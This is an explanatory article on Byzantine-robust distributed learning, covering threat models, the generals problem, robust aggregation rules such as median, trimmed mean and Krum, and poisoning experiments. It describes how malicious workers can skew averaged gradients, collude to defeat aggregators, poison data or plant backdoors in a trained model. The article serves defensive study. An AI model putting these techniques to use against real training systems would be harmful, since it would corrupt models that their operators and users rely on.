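# Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with One Master and Many Workers: The Threat Model and the Cost of Communication

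## How one master and many workers train a model

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train a model on many machines when some of them may send false results. Usually, one central machine, the master, holds the model. The other machines, the workers, hold the training data, compute how the model should change and send their answers to the master, which combines them. Honest workers follow the protocol, but Byzantine workers may send anything, through fault or malice, and the master does not know which workers are Byzantine. Researchers want to know how good a model the master can still obtain, how much protecting the training reduces accuracy, and how much extra computation and communication it requires.

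### Loss, gradient and gradient descent

Here a model is a list w of d numbers, called its parameters. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained a small network for reading handwritten digits with d = 199,210. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A loss function ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model does on one data point z. In linear regression, where each data point pairs an input x with a number y to predict, the usual loss is half the squared error, ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)². Training looks for the parameters that minimize F(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], the average loss over the distribution the data come from. That distribution is unknown, so in practice training minimizes the average over the available data. Because those data are finite, some error remains even on a single honest machine.

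The gradient ∇F(w) is a vector of d numbers, one per parameter, which says how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent takes repeated steps in the opposite direction:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇F(wₜ)

Here η is the step size. How quickly training converges depends on the shape of the loss. The easiest case is a strongly convex loss, a bowl whose curvature is at least some λ > 0 everywhere. Let L be an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, recall the textbook result that, with η = λ/(2L²), each step multiplies the distance to the best parameters by at most √(1 − (λ/2L)²). If λ is half of L, that factor is about 0.97, and about 22 steps are enough to halve the distance. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and theorems about them guarantee less,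 typically only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

Computing the gradient over a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of data points. The estimate equals the true gradient on average, but individual estimates vary around it. Averaging over a batch divides their standard deviation by the square root of the batch size (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*), so a batch four times as large halves it. This noise slows training. Even on a strongly convex loss, SGD with one data point per step reduces the error only in proportion to 1/t after t steps, rather than by a constant factor per step as with the full gradient.

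### One round

Suppose now that m workers hold n data points each, and that f of the workers are Byzantine, a fraction α = f/m. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round:

1. The master broadcasts the current parameters wₜ to all workers.
2. Each worker i computes a gradient gᵢ of the loss on its own data at wₜ, using all n points or a random batch of them.
3. Each worker uploads gᵢ, a vector of d numbers.
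4. The master averages the m vectors.
5. The master updates the model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m.

If every worker is honest and uses all its data, the average in step 4 equals the gradient over all nm data points, so the master takes the same step that one machine holding the entire dataset would take. When workers hold unequal amounts of data, McMahan and colleagues weight each gradient by the worker's share of the total. They also let workers take several steps of their own before replying, to send fewer messages.

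The aggregation rule is the function that turns the workers' vectors into one update. The usual rule is averaging, but a single Byzantine worker can move the average to any value. Most methods in this field change only step 4 of the round. Chen and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since existing systems already run gradient descent and would need only small code changes.

Each round is synchronous, meaning that the master waits for every worker, so in the theory a missing message is suspicious. Chen and colleagues conclude that a worker that sends nothing is Byzantine, while Blanchard and colleagues have the master replace the missing message with a zero vector. On phones, however, missing messages are routine. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of training on phones and across organisations, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) expect 5% or more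 of the devices in a round to fail or drop out, for instance because somebody unplugs the phone.

The round also depends entirely on the master being trustworthy. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it is reliable and note that classical replication techniques could remove this single point of failure. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows several machines to simulate the central device by running a protocol together. Peer-to-peer learning has no master. Each machine exchanges parameters with a few neighbours, and no single copy of the model is the official one. The terms for these systems vary between papers. The overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) classes master–worker systems as "distributed" rather than "decentralized" learning, but notes that some authors treat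 the two words as synonyms and others reverse them. Chen and colleagues, for example, call their master–worker system decentralized.

### Data centres and federated learning

Companies first trained this way inside data centres, because one machine could not store the data or do the computing fast enough. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Google image classifier that reportedly used 16,000 processors in 2012. One operator owns everything in a data centre, so it can shuffle the data and divide them evenly among the workers, and any worker can read any part of the dataset.

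Federated learning trains a model on data that many owners already hold. McMahan and colleagues coined the term in 2016 with phones in mind. Their examples were a model that predicts which photos a user will look at again and a keyboard that predicts the next word. The keyboard's training data include everything a person types, including passwords. In their scheme, each phone keeps its data and sends only an update to the model. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority, still describes federated learning as several devices or organisations training a shared model while the raw data stay where they are.

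Avent and colleagues give 1 to 1,000 workers as typical for a data centre and 2 to 100 when the workers are organisations. When the workers are phones or other devices, the population can reach ten billion. Training a typical model on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each phone probably takes part only once, which makes it hard to use a defence that relies on a worker's past messages.

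Hospitals are the standard example of organisations that train a model together. Boutros (2026) writes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large, but their records are spread across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. Banks have trained fraud detectors together for similar reasons, and Apple has used the method for Siri and its keyboard.

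Google has since moved part of this work back to the server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now trains models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted training data, and trusted execution environments compute the gradients. These are server machines whose hardware keeps their memory confidential and can prove to outsiders which program is running. One such machine, the root, assigns work to the others, so the system still has a master and workers, but the phones are no longer the workers. A hijacked phone could presumably still upload false data, but it could not send an arbitrary gradient, which leaves an attacker with much less power than the Byzantine literature assumes.

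### Why honest gradients differ

If all honest workers held the same data and used all of it, they would all send the same vector. The master could then defend against Byzantine workers by taking whichever vector a majority had sent. In their tutorial *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, Pinot and Gupta (2023) use this case to show that the defense becomes harder the more the honest gradients vary.

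Honest workers' gradients differ even when all their data come from one distribution, because each worker sees a different finite sample. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, the data have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the loss on a data point z is ½(w − z)². A worker's gradient is then w minus the average of its own data. With n = 400 points per worker, honest gradients at w = 0 scatter around −5 with a standard deviation of 2/√400 = 0.1. The average of the gradients from m = 100 honest workers has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√100 = 0.01.

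A Byzantine worker that sends −50 stands out at once, but ten that each send −4.8 do not. Their values lie two standard deviations from the centre, and about two of the 90 honest workers will send values at least as far out on the same side by chance. Together, the ten still shift the average by 0.02, twice its ordinary random error. If they send values 0.2 above the honest centre in every round, no single message looks odd, but training settles at 4.98.

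More data per worker reduces the scatter of honest gradients, which shrinks like 1/√n, and larger batches also reduce it. More parameters have the opposite effect. When each coordinate of a gradient scatters independently, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters. With a scatter of 0.1 per coordinate and a million parameters, that distance is about 100. A malicious vector can therefore be far from the true gradient even if each of its coordinates looks ordinary. Because a fixed distance is a poor measure of how good a defence is, Bareilles and colleagues measure the squared error of an aggregation rule relative to the spread of the honest vectors.

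Heterogeneity, meaning differences between the honest workers' data themselves, adds a spread of another kind. Let half the workers in the invented case hold data with mean 4 and the other half data with mean 6. Their gradients at w = 0 now cluster around −4 and −6, and no amount of extra data will bring the clusters together. Phones are like this. What a phone stores reflects one person's habits, some people type far more than others, and McMahan and colleagues allow for the possibility that the loss on one phone is an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss overall. (The literature writes "IID", for independent and identically distributed, when all data come from one distribution, and "non-IID" when they do not.)

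Heterogeneity makes attackers harder to detect, and it can make an honest worker with unusual data look like an attacker. If the master discards that worker's gradient, the model learns nothing from the worker's data, which may be the records of the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Pinot and Gupta also restate the training goal as a small average loss over the honest workers' data alone, because the model should not fit whatever data Byzantine workers claim to hold.

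### How the Byzantine question entered machine learning

The word "Byzantine" comes from research on fault-tolerant computing in the early 1980s, and statisticians had studied estimation from contaminated data for decades. Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, combined these ideas for data spread over many machines. In their method, each machine fits a complete model to its own share of the data and reports it once. The reports are then combined by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, instead of their average. With k machines and the bad data placed as harmfully as possible, averaging can cut the tolerable share of bad data by a factor of k, whereas the geometric median cuts it by at most a factor of 2. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues studied the problem in SGD, where an attacker can interfere in every round. They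 proved that no weighted sum of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker, and proposed Krum, a rule that picks a vector close to most of the others. In the same year, Chen, Su and Xu proposed having the master average the gradients in groups and take the geometric median of the group averages. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the best accuracy any method could reach and compared earlier work with that limit. They noted that the error Feng and colleagues had proved, of order 1/√n, is no better than what one honest worker could achieve alone. Most solutions since then have built on SGD, according to the survey *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer*.

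Two foundational papers, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Yin and colleagues, name federated learning as a motivation but assume that every worker holds the same number of data points, all drawn from one distribution. Those are the conditions of a well-run data centre. Chen and colleagues said they were leaving uneven data and phones that connect and disconnect for later work.

### Notation

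Throughout, m is the number of workers, f the number of Byzantine workers, α = f/m their fraction, n the number of data points per worker and d the number of parameters. This notation follows Yin and colleagues, except that they write f for the loss. Notation varies across the original papers, and some swap m and n.

| Source | Workers | Byzantine workers | Data points per worker | Letters with another meaning |
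|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | m | f = αm | n | |
| Feng and colleagues | k | γk | (n + n₁)/k | n counts the clean data points on all machines together |
| McMahan and colleagues | K | none | nₖ | n is the total number of data points, m the number of workers in one round, f the loss |
| Blanchard and colleagues | n | f | no letter | α is an angle |
| Chen and colleagues | m | q | N/m | f is the loss |
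| Yin and colleagues | m | αm | n | f is the loss |
| Pinot and Gupta | n | f | m | |
| Bareilles and colleagues | n | f | no letter | m is the number of vectors that one aggregation rule, MultiKrum, averages |

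## What a Byzantine worker is assumed to be able to do

In each round, the master receives m vectors. Under the threat model, an honest worker i sends its gradient gᵢ, and a Byzantine worker can send any vector. Most papers share this definition, along with a few assumptions about what Byzantine workers know and how they cooperate.

### What the attacker can do

The threat model allows Byzantine workers to send any message because nobody can list in advance everything that can go wrong in a large system. Yin and colleagues mention crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation, unreliable communication channels and, in federated learning, coordinated attacks. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders can easily reprogram phones and take full control of them. A Byzantine worker can also send correct gradients for a thousand rounds and then a false one, or send correct gradients throughout, so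 a guarantee against f Byzantine workers also holds when there are fewer.

Byzantine workers can also collude, for example when one attacker has taken over several machines. Blanchard and colleagues show why this matters using a rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is always the vector nearest to the average. Suppose the model has one parameter, nine honest workers send 0 and one Byzantine worker sends 1,000. The average is 100, which is closer to 0 than to 1,000, so the master picks 0. But with eight honest workers and two Byzantine ones, one Byzantine worker can send 900 and the other 100. The average is again 100, so the master picks the Byzantine worker's 100.

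The model also gives Byzantine workers full knowledge of the system. Chen and colleagues include the number of workers, the data on every machine, the programs that the workers and the master run, and the random numbers that the master draws. Blanchard and colleagues include the vectors that the other workers send, so an attacker can read the honest gradients before choosing its own. A defence therefore cannot rely on secrecy. For example, if the master averages a random subset of the vectors in each round to try to avoid the Byzantine ones, an attacker that knows the random numbers can tell when its vector will be included and attack only in those rounds.

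The attacker's full knowledge also makes the proofs harder. Training reuses the same data in every round, so the parameters come to depend on the data, and an attacker who sees the data can steer the model towards parameters where the sample is misleading. Proving that the workers' gradients are accurate at one fixed set of parameters is therefore not enough. Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both prove accuracy at all parameters simultaneously.

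The master knows an upper bound on f but not which workers are Byzantine. If it knew their identities, it could ignore them. Chen and colleagues justify the known bound by saying that an operator can estimate it from past failure statistics. That is reasonable for hardware with a track record, but past failures are weak evidence of how many machines an attacker will control. The overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* describes the number in practice as a crude upper bound.

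### What the attacker cannot do

The master always follows its program. If an attacker controlled it, no aggregation rule would help, because the attacker could write the parameters directly. Honest workers' messages also reach the master unchanged and correctly attributed to their senders. Without that protection, an attacker could rewrite every gradient in transit or have one machine pose as a hundred workers, so a limit on f would not limit how many gradients the attacker controls.

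These assumptions about messages go back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which requires that every message arrive correctly and that the receiver know who sent it and be able to detect a missing message. Real networks do lose and damage messages. The paper notes that a broken line between two machines looks the same as a fault in one of them, so it counts both toward the same limit on faults. By the same logic, an honest worker with a bad connection counts toward the limit of f Byzantine workers.

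Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot damage the data stored on a worker. They need this assumption because their attacker may control different workers in different rounds, and a worker with damaged data would keep sending wrong gradients after the attacker had moved on. Their method still works if the attacker damages the data of at most f different workers over all rounds.

A Byzantine worker may also send nothing. The master then substitutes a zero vector in Blanchard and colleagues' model, or an arbitrary value in Chen and colleagues'. Neither helps the attacker, because it could have sent that vector itself. The master needs a deadline to detect silence. Lamport and colleagues show that this requires a known maximum time for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that agree to within a known margin. If the maximum time is 60 seconds and the margin is one second,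 the master can stop waiting after 61 seconds. An honest worker that misses the deadline counts as Byzantine for that round. On phones, where 5% or more of the devices may drop out of a round, silence alone could use up a limit of α = 0.05.

### The Byzantine generals and the one-third limit

Lamport and colleagues worked on reliable computers, with funding from NASA and the US Army's missile defence programme. They described the problem as a story in which generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat, although some are traitors. In a later note on their paper, Lamport explains that he had seen a story about dining philosophers draw a lot of attention to another computing problem. His generals were at first Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanian to read the paper and object. A colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that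 Albanians also lived elsewhere, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine.

In the paper, the loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The main result is that, without signatures, this is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. The smallest impossible case has a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three is a traitor.

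Suppose Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, while Lieutenant 2 reports that he was ordered to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever he is ordered to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

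The argument extends to larger armies. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and cope with one traitor among the three, which is impossible. Agreement despite f traitors therefore needs at least 3f + 1 generals. If signatures cannot be forged, the generals can tolerate any number of traitors, because the lieutenants can show each other the commander's signed orders and expose any contradiction.

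A trusted master avoids this difficulty. It broadcasts the same parameters to every worker, so the workers never have to agree with each other. The master must still meet the generals' other requirement, that a few traitors must not be able to bring about a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote or a median for this, and an honest majority is enough. An honest majority is also necessary. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no algorithm can in general guarantee any level of accuracy once f reaches m/2. Signatures do not change this limit, because a worker can sign a false gradient.

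A group of 100 machines can tolerate up to 33 Byzantine machines if it must reach agreement without a master or signatures, and up to 49 if it has a master. The master also reduces the number of messages. With the generals' basic method, ten generals may need up to 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages to agree on a single order despite three traitors, while ten workers and a master exchange 20 messages per round.

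Machines without a master can still run algorithms designed for a master, but the one-third limit and the need for agreement return. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that they can do so with a broadcast protocol that makes all honest machines accept the same message, provided every machine can reach every other and f < m/3. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) likewise requires agreement, defining success as all honest machines arriving at an identical model.

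### Other faults and attacks

The Byzantine model covers many milder problems, because a worker that may send anything may also send what a broken machine would send.

| Fault or attack | What the master receives | How it differs from the full Byzantine model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Correct gradients, then nothing | The worker never sends false information |
| Slow machine | A correct gradient, but late | The worker follows the protocol and misses the deadline |
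| Random hardware error | A wrong vector | The error has no purpose and does not respond to other workers' messages |
| Data poisoning | The true gradient of false data | The attacker picks the data before training and cannot pick the vector directly |
| Backdoor | Any vector that serves the attacker's goal | The term describes what the attacker wants, rather than what it can do |

Data poisoning comes closest to a Byzantine attack. Boudou and colleagues define a poisoned worker as one that runs the correct program on data constructed by an attacker who has full knowledge of the distributions the honest data come from. Earlier work had found that the two kinds of attack do similar harm, as measured by the loss on the training data. But in experiments, Byzantine workers consistently harmed the model's performance on new data more than poisoned workers did, and nobody knew whether Byzantine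 attacks were really more powerful or the poisoning attacks were just weak.

Boudou and colleagues prove that Byzantine workers can make a trained model more sensitive to single data points than poisoned workers can, at least for convex losses, a robust rule called SMEA and f ≥ m/3. They measure sensitivity by how far the model's loss can change when one honest data point changes, since a method that depends heavily on single data points generalizes badly. Poisoned workers add a term of order f/(m − f) to this sensitivity, and Byzantine workers add at least a term of order √(f/(m − 2f)). With m = 100 and f = 49, these expressions are 0.96 and 4.95, before constant factors. For f < m/3 there is no comparably strong lower bound, so the size of the gap is unknown when attackers are few.

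Their proof shows that the extra power consists of choosing what to send during training, without being limited to gradients that data can produce. Take ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter. Three honest workers send +1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0. With one parameter, SMEA averages the m − f = 6 values that have the smallest variance. If all four Byzantine workers send 2.06, SMEA selects those four values and two of the +1s, and the average is 1.71. Now suppose one data point changes, so that one honest gradient moves slightly. The Byzantine workers see this and send a huge value instead, which the master discards, and the average falls back to about 0, so a single data point has determined whether the model moves. Poisoned workers cannot do this, because they commit to their data before training starts and, in this example, no data point can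 produce a gradient above 1.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. For example, a digit reader might work normally except that it reads any 7 with a dot in the corner as a 1. The attacker could plant this with poisoned data or by sending arbitrary vectors, so backdoors fit within the Byzantine threat model. The usual guarantees do not rule out backdoors because they bound the average loss on honest data or the size of the gradient, and the backdoor hardly affects either if honest data contain almost no 7s with dots.

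### Hard cases

Whether a worker counts towards f can depend on what a paper assumes about honest data. A hospital with unusual patients follows the protocol, so by the definition it is honest however far its vector lies from the rest. Yet Blanchard and colleagues name biases in how the data are spread among the machines as one possible cause of Byzantine failures. They assume that all honest gradients come from one distribution, which is not true of a worker with biased data. Boudou and colleagues let each honest worker have its own distribution and aim for a low average loss over all honest workers, so under their definition discarding the hospital's gradient is a mistake.

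A worker that copies another worker's update breaks the protocol and is therefore Byzantine, even though the gradient it sends is valid. Copying does little harm if all workers' data come from one distribution, because it only counts one sample twice, but it becomes a real attack if the data are heterogeneous. Suppose 40 honest workers hold data with mean 4, another 40 hold data with mean 6, and the model is to estimate the overall mean, 5. Twenty Byzantine workers all copy a worker from the second group. If the master averages the gradients, training settles at 5.2. If it takes their median, a standard robust choice, training settles at 6, because 60 of the 100 gradients now come from data with mean 6. The master could check for exact duplicates, but the Byzantine workers could evade the check by adding a little noise.

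A worker whose messages are wrong by too little to stand out is just as Byzantine as one that sends enormous numbers, and Yin and colleagues warn that even a few such workers can do significant damage. Much of the theory is therefore about how far Byzantine workers can move the result while their messages still look plausible, and it does not require the master to identify them.

### Changing workers and scattered errors

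In Chen and colleagues' version of the model, the attacker may pick a new set of f workers in every round. Although this makes no difference to a rule that uses only the current round's vectors, it is a serious problem for a master that relies on each worker's past messages. An attacker that controls 10 of 100 workers at a time can corrupt all 100 histories in ten rounds by choosing 10 new workers each round.

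Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, point out that most methods assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers, which doesn't fit machines that malfunction occasionally or attacks that last a limited time. Their method, DynaBRO, tolerates any number of changes to the set that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so it does not tolerate a set that changes completely in every round. If the number of changes is of order √T, or around 100 in 10,000 rounds, DynaBRO converges nearly as fast as the best methods for a fixed set. It also adapts its step size so that the master does not need to know α in advance.

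Errors may also be scattered across workers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, treat each round's messages as a table with m rows, one per worker, and d columns, one per parameter. In the standard model, all false values lie in the same f rows. Their generalized model allows up to f false values in each column, in any rows, which relaxes the assumption that honest workers' messages arrive unchanged.

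Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) explain in *Phocas* that such errors can arise in the network or in the master's own network interfaces. They cite a wireless technology that is vulnerable to bit-flipping attacks that encryption does not prevent. In one experiment with 20 workers, they flipped bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 columns. Every worker's vector contained errors, so all 20 workers were Byzantine by the standard definition. Krum failed, and Xie and colleagues prove that every rule that returns one of the received vectors must fail in this model. A median taken separately in each column can still work if fewer than half of the values in each column are false.

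### Weaker adversaries

Some papers obtain simpler or more efficient methods by limiting what the attacker can do. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) study a method in which each worker sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient, and the master takes a majority vote on each entry. Their "blind multiplicative" adversary may multiply each entry of its own gradient by any number, but must choose the numbers before it sees the gradient. It can therefore rescale its gradient, randomize the signs or reverse them all. Bernstein and colleagues accept that more general adversaries exist and defend this one as a model of network faults.

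Adversaries are much weaker when they are blind, meaning that they don't know the true direction of the gradient. Suppose that, for some parameter, noise makes each honest worker's sign correct only 60% of the time, and that 40 of 100 workers are adversaries. The 60 honest workers cast 36 correct votes on average. Blind adversaries that reverse their signs vote correctly whenever their own gradient estimate is wrong, which adds 16 correct votes on average, so the correct sign wins with 52. Adversaries that know the true direction can always vote against it, which leaves the correct sign with 36 votes, and it loses. The fraction of adversaries is the same in both cases, so a tolerated fraction α means little unless we also know what the attackers know.

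Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2019), in *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback*, criticize the blind adversary as too limited, but they also analyse a restricted adversary. Here a Byzantine worker may feed any vector into the compressor, the function that shortens a vector before sending it, but must run the compressor correctly. They argue that this is realistic when compression happens outside the worker, for instance in a communication library or in a network switch that serves a rack of servers. The assumption seems harder to defend when an attacker controls a phone that does its own compressing.

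Ghosh and colleagues then drop the restriction. Their master filters vectors by length, and it must now measure each length itself, because a Byzantine worker could send a long vector and report a short length. The error grows somewhat but stays of the same order, and the method tolerates fewer Byzantine workers at a given level of compression.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Lamport and colleagues argued for worst-case modelling while admitting that their solutions required a lot of time and many messages. They wrote that the only way to reduce these requirements is to make assumptions about how machines fail, for example that a computer may stop answering but never answers wrongly. They held that systems needing extremely high reliability cannot rely on such assumptions. Deliberate attacks strengthen the argument, because an attacker can learn which behaviour a defence assumes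 will not occur and then choose it.

Critics reply that real faults are rarely so sophisticated. Xie and colleagues note that an attacker may find it difficult to obtain other workers' information, so they run a more realistic test with an attacker that only flips four fixed bits in individual numbers. Bernstein and colleagues object to the overhead of methods that detect and exclude attackers, and add that permanent exclusion gives a faulty worker no chance to recover. Guarding against more attackers than are present can also discard good data. Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate. To prepare for α = 0.4, the master must drop 40% at each end, which leaves only 20 of 100 values even if every worker is honest.

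The assumption of full knowledge exaggerates the threat less when all workers' data come from one distribution than when the data are heterogeneous. With a single distribution, an attacker can learn most of what it needs from the machines it controls. For example, if honest gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker with ten workers can average the gradients those workers would honestly send and locate the centre to within about 0.03, which is precise enough to place false values 0.2 away from it. With heterogeneous data, the attacker can learn much less about the other workers from its own machines.

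The model also makes assumptions that favour the defender: the master cannot be corrupted, f has a known upper bound, and workers cannot create extra identities. These are plausible in a data centre with one owner, though an all-knowing attacker is doubtful there. The assumption of an honest majority is harder to justify in a system that anyone can join.

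## Why averaging fails and what an honest majority makes possible

A single Byzantine worker can set the average to any value, and other weighted sums are no safer.

### One Byzantine worker controls any weighted sum

Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every rule of the form

F(g₁, …, gₘ) = λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ

with fixed weights λᵢ, none of them zero. Plain averaging gives every worker the weight 1/m, and weighting workers by their share of the data is another case. Suppose worker m is Byzantine and wants the master to compute some vector U. It sends

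gₘ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₘ₋₁gₘ₋₁) / λₘ

When the master multiplies this vector by λₘ and adds the other terms, the honest vectors cancel and U remains. For example, if three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a fourth worker can make the average −5 by sending −23.

A Byzantine worker that cannot read the other vectors cannot make the average exactly U, but it can still do a lot of damage. Suppose two Byzantine workers join the same three honest ones and both send −10. The average of the five values is −3.4, so the master moves the parameter in the wrong direction, by more than three times the correct distance. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, is 0.9.

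### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A gradient has d entries, and the simplest way to extend the median to vectors is to take it separately in each coordinate. Yin and colleagues analyse this coordinate-wise median along with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For the trimmed mean, the master sorts the m values in each coordinate, removes the largest βm and the smallest βm, and averages the rest. The trimming fraction β must be at least α, so the master needs an upper bound on the number of Byzantine workers, which the median does not require. In the example with five workers, β = 0.4 removes two values at each end and leaves only the median, 0.9.

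Trimming works even if the master fails to remove every false value. If the master removes the f smallest and f largest values and a false value survives, at least f values lie on each side of it. At most f − 1 of the other values are false, so at least one honest value lies on each side. Every surviving value is therefore within the range of the honest values, and so is the average of the surviving values. The median is also within this range if fewer than half of the values are false.

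Krum works with whole vectors. It grew out of the rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which two colluding workers can defeat, as the example with 900 and 100 showed. An identity explains why. If ḡ is the average of all m vectors, then for any candidate u

Σᵢ ‖u − gᵢ‖² = m‖u − ḡ‖² + Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the rule always picks the vector closest to the average. Two Byzantine workers are enough to exploit this. One shifts the average, and the other sends a vector equal to the shifted average.

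The flaw is that distant vectors count. One remedy is to look for the m − f vectors that lie closest together, but with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the master would have to examine about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets. Krum is a cheaper compromise. For each vector gᵢ, the master adds up the squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours only:

score(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the m − f − 2 vectors gⱼ closest to gᵢ

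The master then uses the vector with the lowest score as the update. With seven workers, suppose the five honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two Byzantine ones each send −10. Each score counts a vector's three nearest neighbours. The three middle honest values score 0.06 each and the outer two score 0.14 each. Each −10 scores 235.45, because two of its three nearest neighbours are honest vectors. Blanchard and colleagues break ties by worker number, so the master uses 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, depending on which workers sent them.

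Krum requires m > 2f + 2, which ensures that at least m − 2f − 2 of the neighbours in every score, and so at least one, are honest. If a Byzantine vector is selected, its score is no higher than any honest vector's, so it cannot be far from its honest neighbours. Krum takes more computation than the coordinate-wise rules because it compares every pair of vectors, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 workers. It also discards most of the honest workers' vectors, since the update comes from a single worker.

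### A common measure of robustness

These rules have different definitions and their inventors proved different things about them. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare them with a single inequality. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any m vectors and every set S of m − f of them,

‖F(g₁, …, gₘ) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖gᵢ − ḡ_S‖²

where ḡ_S is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared error if S is the set of honest workers, and the right side is κ times the spread of their vectors. The inequality must hold for every S because the master does not know which set is the honest one. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, still use this definition.

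In the example with five workers, the honest values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.0067. The median of all five values differs from the honest average by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01, or 1.5 times the spread. The average of all five has a squared error of 19.36, about 2,900 times the spread, and the attackers could make it as large as they wanted, so no finite κ works for averaging once f is at least 1.

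Allouah and colleagues prove the following bounds, in which r stands for f/(m − 2f). The numbers are for m = 100.

| Rule | Proven bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |
| No rule can do better than | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |

Their version of Krum counts slightly more neighbours than the original and needs only m > 2f. The geometric median has the same bound as the coordinate-wise median.

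With few Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean has a much better bound than the other rules, and the difference is not just a weakness of the proofs. If 50 honest workers send −1, another 50 send +1, and one Byzantine worker sends +1, the honest average is 0 and the spread is 1. The median and Krum both return +1, because 51 of the 101 values are +1. So κ is at least 1 for both rules, even though only one worker in 101 is Byzantine. The trimmed mean removes one value at each end and returns 1/99, about 0.01.

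### Experiments with false labels

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images evenly and at random among the workers. On the Byzantine workers, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. Those workers then computed correct gradients on the mislabeled data, which makes this a data-poisoning attack. Yin and colleagues chose it because the resulting messages have moderate values and do not stand out.

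The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network. For the neural network, each worker used a random 10% of its data in each round. Another experiment tested a one-round method, in which each worker trains a complete model and the master combines the finished models. In that test, the Byzantine workers' data had random labels.

| Model | Workers (Byzantine) | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
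|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

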